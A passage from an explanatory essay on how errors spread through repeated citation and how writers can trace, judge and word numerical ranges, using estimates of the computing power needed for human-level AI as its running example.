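The medical rates can illustrate how errors might accumulate as a range is repeated. Suppose each author copies from the last, nobody goes back to the original, and each copy has a 16.9% chance of introducing an error. The chance that the claim is still correct after four copies is 0.831^4, or 48%. If only major errors count, at 8.0% a copy, the chance falls below half after nine copies. These figures are only illustrative, because errors aren't independent and a range differs from a medical finding. Errors may well be more common for a range, since an author can lose either endpoint, the unit, the quantity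 or the coverage.

### How repetition creates authority

Error rates count every citation equally, but some errors spread much further than others. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, mapped the citations behind one claim about the muscle disease inclusion body myositis. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibres. He found 242 papers that discussed the claim, with 675 citations between them, and classified each citation by whether it supported the claim.

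The experimental evidence he compared came from only ten of these papers, four supportive and six critical. The four supportive papers, all from one laboratory, received 94% of the 214 citations to the ten. Two of the critical papers came from the same laboratory, so authors seem to have ignored the unwelcome results rather than the people who found them.

Greenberg also shows how a hypothesis can come to be cited as fact. One paper proposed that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" of the disease, and a later paper cited it as stating that the deposits come before other damage. Dropping Bostrom's "probably" is the same kind of change. Of the 37 citations supporting the idea that the protein appears early, nine were to papers that contained nothing about timing.

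A few early misreadings of a study can reach many readers through later citations. One study found no β amyloid or its precursor in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, but three later papers cited it as confirming the claim. Within ten years, those three citations were part of 7,848 chains of supportive citations. That count exaggerates the spread, because chains multiply much faster than citations do. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold, while the number of supportive chains grew 777-fold.

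Four review papers by one research group appeared in 95% of the chains, although none reported new data on the claim. Sandberg and Bostrom's table may play a similar role for brain estimates, so a reader who finds the same figure on several pages could be looking at copies of one table.

Greenberg studied one claim, so his work can't show how common such networks are. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reports a similar pattern in research on removing tumours from the lungs, where a paper that questioned the operation received only two citations from studies in the network. Neither topic is a random sample of science. The studies are more useful for their method, which a reader can apply to a range by collecting every page that repeats it, drawing an arrow from each page to its source, and counting the separate starting points.

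Sometimes a repeated claim can't be traced through its citations to an original source. Researchers who tried this with a much-repeated claim about the number of physicians who die by suicide could identify "no single primary source", according to a reviewer's comment in *Authors’ Response to Peer Reviews of “Representing Physician Suicide Claims as Nanopublications”*. Each chain of citations ended at a document that gave the claim without a citation, didn't appear to contain it, or was inaccessible.

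A trail can also end at a reference that a language model invented, complete with plausible authors and a title. The medical error rates provide little evidence about this, because the quotations that Baethge and Jergas covered date from 1984 to 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of that period. According to an abstract on quotation errors for the Peer Review Congress, it is uncertain how AI will affect the problem, since people can use it both to write articles and to check them. Readers can catch an invented paper fairly easily, because a search for its title finds nothing, but they have to open a real paper to find out that it has nothing to do with the range.

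## Deciding whether to repeat a range, and in what words

After tracing a range, a writer has to decide whether to use it. She can go down this list and stop at the first line that applies:

1. She found the source, and its reasoning still holds. She cites it, with the quantity, unit and probability that its author gave.
2. She found the source, but later work has overtaken it. She gives the range as history, with its date, and adds a newer estimate.
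3. She found only a repetition. She names it and says that it gives no source, or she derives the range again herself.
4. She found nothing. She leaves the number out, or states a range as her own judgement, with a coverage and reasons.

Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s belongs on the first line because anyone can read his derivation. A writer who cites it only has to keep his meaning, that speeds in this range would plausibly be enough. The third line covers cases like the claim about physician suicides, where no chain of citations led to an original source. Deriving a range again makes the writer responsible for its inputs, but it gives readers something they can check.

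When a range's source can't be found, a writer can usually leave the range out without weakening the article. An article about falling chip prices rarely needs to say how much computing power human-level AI takes. If the argument does need a figure, the writer's own range is better than one with no known source, because readers can at least ask her about it.

A range becomes outdated when something its author relied on changes, not simply because it is old. Moravec's estimate from the retina is about as old as Bostrom's calculation from synapses, but newer measurements of firing rates undermine only Bostrom's.

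### Why faster computers didn't test the range

If the running example comes from Bostrom, it belongs on the second line. Supercomputers passed 10^14 operations a second by 2005 and 10^17 by 2020, and human-level AI didn't appear on either occasion. It doesn't follow that the range was too low or that hardware is no longer an obstacle.

Bostrom treated software as a separate condition. He thought a brain-like machine would also need the right learning rules, a suitable initial structure and plenty of sensory input. His "wild guess" was that neuroscience would know enough about the first two by about 2012. Without that knowledge, a computer of any speed would have failed, and nobody could have inferred the required speed from its failure.

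In 2005 Bostrom noted that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. Either a wrong estimate or inadequate software could explain this. He had earlier attributed the field's stagnation in the 1970s and 1980s to hardware, because researchers then had only about 10^6 ops. That explanation is plausible, but it assumes that the requirement is far above 10^6 ops, so it can't also count as evidence for the range.

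### Byrnes's case for 10^14 or less

Steven Byrnes, who writes about the safety of brain-like AI, thinks the requirement is probably below the whole range. In *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, he asks how much computing power it would take to run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, once people have had about three years to make the program efficient. He gives a 75% probability that one gaming PC from January 2023 could run it at human speed. That PC's graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX 4090, performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. He gives an 85% probability that a gaming PC from 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or faster.

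The first of these probabilities leaves at most 25% for all requirements above 8.3 × 10^13 combined, so he can assign at most 25% to the running example.

His argument starts from Carlsmith's mechanistic method. He uses a range of 10^13 to 10^14 signals through synapses each second and allows one FLOP for each, where Carlsmith allowed up to 100, which gives 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. He then argues that engineers who understood the brain's learning algorithm could write it directly for a chip without simulating neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication would take vastly more work. He thinks writing the algorithm directly might reduce the requirement by another factor of 100, to 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s, though he says he is giving that factor without justification.

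In December 2025 Byrnes added an example from video games. A programmer who wanted a perfectly faithful emulator of the 1990 Super Nintendo struggled to run it in real time on a 3 GHz PC, although the console ran at about 3 MHz. Rougher emulators had played the same games on 25 MHz PCs in the 1990s, usually with patches for particular games. The example supports the direction of his argument, but it is weak evidence for the size of the saving for brains, because programmers know exactly what a games console is supposed to do.

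Byrnes calls 10^14 FLOP/s a "very conservative upper bound", yet he gives a one in four chance that the card isn't enough, mostly because of doubts outside the calculation. He thinks the most likely problem is that researchers will miss some principle that makes brains efficient and will make up for it with scale. The hardware they need could then be far above an estimate based on the brain's signals.

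Memory is the weakest part of the case. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes, which the card could read through 100 times a second. In June 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader pointed to Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. The card could read through 100 gigabytes only ten times a second, and that much wouldn't fit in the 16 gigabytes of memory he had assumed. He left his probabilities unchanged because he had already allowed for errors of this kind.

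The critic who objected that graphics chips are fast only on dense grids of numbers accepts Byrnes's count of signals but fills in the brain's missing connections with zeros, making 10^15 connections in all. Updating them 100 times a second takes 10^17 FLOP/s, which is very different from Byrnes's answer. The critic adds that moving the data would be a tighter limit than arithmetic and would require about 100 such cards. Byrnes replies that the brain doesn't seem to get more thinking out of each operation than a language model does. By his rough count, GPT-3 used a tenth as much computation as the brain's language areas for a comparable step of thought.

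They agree about the biology but disagree about how well a program can fit the brain's work to existing chips. That disagreement spans the whole range in the running example, and more precise measurements of neurons wouldn't settle it.

Byrnes also cites a median forecast of 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s from 108 people on Metaculus, a forecasting site. He considers it at least three and a half orders of magnitude too high, but notes that the Metaculus question required much less than matching von Neumann's abilities. People might meet that requirement with an enormous, inefficient model. A writer who presented the two figures as rival estimates of "human-level AI" would be comparing different quantities.

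### What current models use

Current AI models provide evidence that doesn't depend on neuroscience. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens a second the world's NVIDIA GB200 and GB300 chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6 and each user received at least 35 tokens a second. Kimi K2.6 was then the most capable open model on Epoch's index.

The chips had a combined peak speed of about 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic. Dividing this by Epoch's totals and multiplying by 35 gives each user's share of the hardware:

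| Tokens in the prompt | Output tokens per second, all chips | Peak FLOP/s per user |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 7 × 10^13 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 2.5 × 10^14 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 3 × 10^15 |

These shares run from just below the bottom of the running example to about its logarithmic middle. The chips' rated speeds would be lower in 16-bit arithmetic. The shares also exceed the arithmetic actually performed, because chips often wait for data while generating an answer. On the other hand, the shares are this small only because hundreds of users split each machine. The model's parameters take up 500 gigabytes, which is too much for Byrnes's gaming PC as he describes it, even though the PC could nearly handle the arithmetic for a short prompt. Companies with closed models publish too little about their designs for anyone to say how much those models differ from this one.

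If a model running at 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s writes software as well as a professional, that speed is enough for writing software, and anyone who thought the work needed 10^17 FLOP/s was wrong. But the model's success doesn't show that 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s is enough for everything else people do, and if it fails at another task, the cause may be its training rather than its speed.

A list of tasks that models can do lowers the plausible requirement for those tasks, but it lowers the requirement for human-level AI only to the extent that the tasks are representative. Chess is the standard cautionary example. In a 2018 remark quoted by Byrnes, Paul Christiano says that beating people at chess takes a brain much smaller than an insect's. He thinks science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but that it isn't clear how much better. Byrnes thinks the main gap is in working out how to do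 something new, which a test of familiar tasks can easily miss.

This evidence makes the running example look dated but doesn't refute it. Bostrom expected 10^14 to be about the entry level, and there are now serious arguments for less. The top of the range assumes a firing rate that is almost certainly too high, but hardware poorly suited to the brain's wiring could still raise the requirement to 10^17. A writer who wants a current brain-based range would do better to use Carlsmith's.

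### Do wide ranges cost trust?

Some writers leave out a range because they fear it will make them look ignorant. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. Participants read short texts about subjects such as unemployment or the number of tigers in India. Some saw only a number, some saw it with a range, and some saw it with a sentence saying it could be somewhat higher or lower.

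The table gives the pooled results as differences, in standard deviations, from the group that saw only a number. People usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| | Number with a range | Number with a vague sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Readers noticed the ranges but lost little trust in the numbers and almost none in the people who produced them. A fifth experiment, with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website, put a range beside the unemployment rate in a real article and found no significant loss of trust.

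In the third experiment, a range printed beside a central figure didn't significantly reduce trust in the number, but the same range printed alone reduced it by roughly 0.35 standard deviations. This is a reason to add a median to the running example, which has no central estimate, if the forecaster has one. In the same experiment, readers who saw the word "estimated" before a number thought it about as certain as readers who saw the number alone did, so the word is no substitute for a range.

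Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in twelve countries. A range of 10% to 34% around a hospital admission rate of 17% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, but didn't significantly lower trust in the source. They then gave 2,309 people in Britain figures for COVID-19 deaths, either for the past week or as a forecast for the next one. The ranges had no significant effect on trust in either case. However, they also cite a study in which people who saw a range for future deaths trusted scientists less.

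None of these experiments tested a range close to a thousandfold. The widest, for the fall in unemployment, ran from 17,000 to 215,000, a factor of about 13. Kerr and colleagues' widest range was about threefold. A reader may well see a threefold range as honest but a thousandfold range as an admission that nobody knows anything.

Readers may also fail to notice how wide a range is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled a range, readers' sense of how uncertain the number was didn't change significantly. They suggest that readers couldn't tell without context whether a range was wide or narrow. A writer can supply that context by comparing the endpoints to something familiar. "Between a fortieth of a current AI chip and 25 of them" is easier to picture than two figures in TFLOP/s, as long as the writer names the chip and the number format.

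### Words for probability

Coverage needs a number too, and the best evidence for this comes from climate reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, defines "likely" as a probability of more than 66% and "very likely" as more than 90%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) describes a study in which 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois read 13 sentences and gave the lowest, highest and best values they thought the IPCC's authors meant.

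Few people gave ranges that fitted the definitions. For "very likely", only 3% of people without the definitions gave a range wholly above 90%, compared with 6% of those who could look them up at any time. For "likely", the figures were 8% and 16%. People interpreted the words as closer to the middle of the scale than the definitions did, so they took strong claims to be weaker than intended.

A later study covered 25 samples and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. According to *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), one group saw the words and a table of definitions, while the other saw the numbers beside the words in every sentence. The second format brought answers closer to the definitions in every sample. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reports that most readers took "very likely" to mean around 70%, and that adding numbers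 doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme words.

Even so, only about 40% of people who saw the numbers gave answers that matched them, according to Verma, Howgego and Padma in SciDev.Net. Budescu told them that some people's opinions about the climate may have influenced their answers. If so, a reader who already thinks human-level AI is far away may still interpret a printed "80%" to fit that view.

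Another remedy is to change the definitions to match how people already use the words. Budescu reports that definitions fitted to American readers' usage agreed with about 40% of Australian and British readers' interpretations, compared with 26% for the IPCC's definitions. Most interpretations still differed from the fitted definitions.

These studies were about the probability of events and didn't test whether readers understand the coverage of a range. Their lesson probably applies to ranges too, since coverage is also a probability. If people disagree this much about "very likely", which has an official definition, they can't know from Bostrom's undefined "probably" how much to trust his endpoints. A writer should print the percentage beside the range each time she uses it. If the source gives none, she should say so and not supply one herself.

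### Ignoring a risk because the range is wide

A reader may understand a range and still misuse it. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander describes people who argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He is criticizing the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody can foresee the results of a technology as radical as AI, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press. Cowen called catastrophe from AI a "distant possibility", like every other imaginable future, and thought society should go ahead with AI.

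Alexander answers three possible versions of the argument. The first is that inventions almost never wipe out humanity, so AI probably won't either. He replies that the estimate depends on the comparison one chooses. The risk looks near zero if one counts past inventions, but close to 100% if one counts the times a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor. The second version is that catastrophe is only one of a hundred possible outcomes and so has a 1% chance. But the outcomes need not be equally likely, and anyone could lower the figure by listing more of them. The third is that a risk counts as zero until it is proved. Alexander compares this to the early days of COVID-19, when some doctors treated a lack of studies on human transmission as a reason not to worry.

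Alexander's replies work against anyone who concludes that something is safe because it is unknown. They may not be entirely fair to Cowen, who also argued that long chains of reasoning make events seem more predictable than they are, and that it is easier to tell a story of destruction than to see how a society will hold together. Those are decent reasons to give elaborate forecasts less weight, but they don't establish what to believe instead. Alexander, whose own number is 33%, is right to ask Cowen for his.

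Alexander's own rule, that someone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it 50%, faces the same objection he raises against the second version of Cowen's argument. It depends on how one counts the answers, since a question can be divided into two or into ten.

In the running example, 80% coverage and a log-normal distribution imply a one in three chance that the requirement is below 10^15 FLOP/s, about what one current chip might deliver. Someone who dismisses the range as uselessly wide is, in practice, ignoring that chance. The width doesn't justify alarm either, because a requirement above 10^16 FLOP/s is just as likely as one below 10^15. The sensible response is to ask how a plan would fare if the true requirement lay near each end of the range.

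Budescu and colleagues note that some critics of the IPCC use uncertainty as an excuse to dismiss its findings altogether. A writer can't prevent this, but she can make it harder by stating which values the range excludes and how likely the worrying values are.

### Quoting only one end

Writers can support almost any argument by accurately quoting one end of a range that spans three orders of magnitude. Someone arguing that AI is close can write that it "may need as little as 100 TFLOP/s", while someone arguing that it is far away can write that it "may need up to 100,000".

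Quoting one end of a range is defensible when that end matters most, but a bare "as little as" doesn't tell readers whether the low end has a probability of 5% or 50%. An engineer who designs a bridge cares about the heaviest load, and a government worried about untraceable AI cares about the smallest computer that could run it. Byrnes gives the government's concern as one of his reasons for asking the question, but he answers by giving a probability that one PC is enough and listing the ways he could be wrong.

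A writer with a good reason to rely on one end of a range should state that reason, how likely the value is to fall at or beyond that end, and what the other end is. As a check, she can ask whether she would let an opponent use the other end in the same way.

### Three faulty sentences

"Scientists estimate that human-level AI needs 100 to 100,000 TFLOP/s." This has no date and no named source, turns one philosopher's estimate into a view shared by scientists, and uses a unit that he didn't. A corrected version would be:

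In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that human-level intelligence probably requires 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second, depending on how well programmers optimise the software. He did not give a percentage chance that the true figure falls within this range. Later estimates of how often neurons fire would lower the upper end by a factor of roughly 100 to 1,000.

"Supercomputers passed 100,000 TFLOP/s years ago, so we already have the hardware for human-level AI." Here the writer treats the top of the range as a proven sufficient amount. She could write instead:

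By 2020 the fastest supercomputer had passed the top of Bostrom's 1998 range. That supports his forecast of hardware speeds, but it doesn't show whether such a machine could run human-level AI, which also depends on software.

"Human-level AI could need as much as 100,000 TFLOP/s, and with estimates a thousandfold apart there is no point in planning for it." This quotes one end and then uses the width as an excuse. Suppose the writer has read Carlsmith's report and is willing to give her own judgement:

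"I think there is an 80% chance that the minimum computing speed needed to run one human-level system at a human pace is between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s, measured as achieved speed in 16-bit arithmetic. I put 10% on it being lower and 10% on it being higher. The endpoints come from Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate for the brain's signalling, but the probabilities are mine. My median is 10^15 FLOP/s, about what one current AI chip delivers in practice, so our plans should cover the possibility that one chip is enough."
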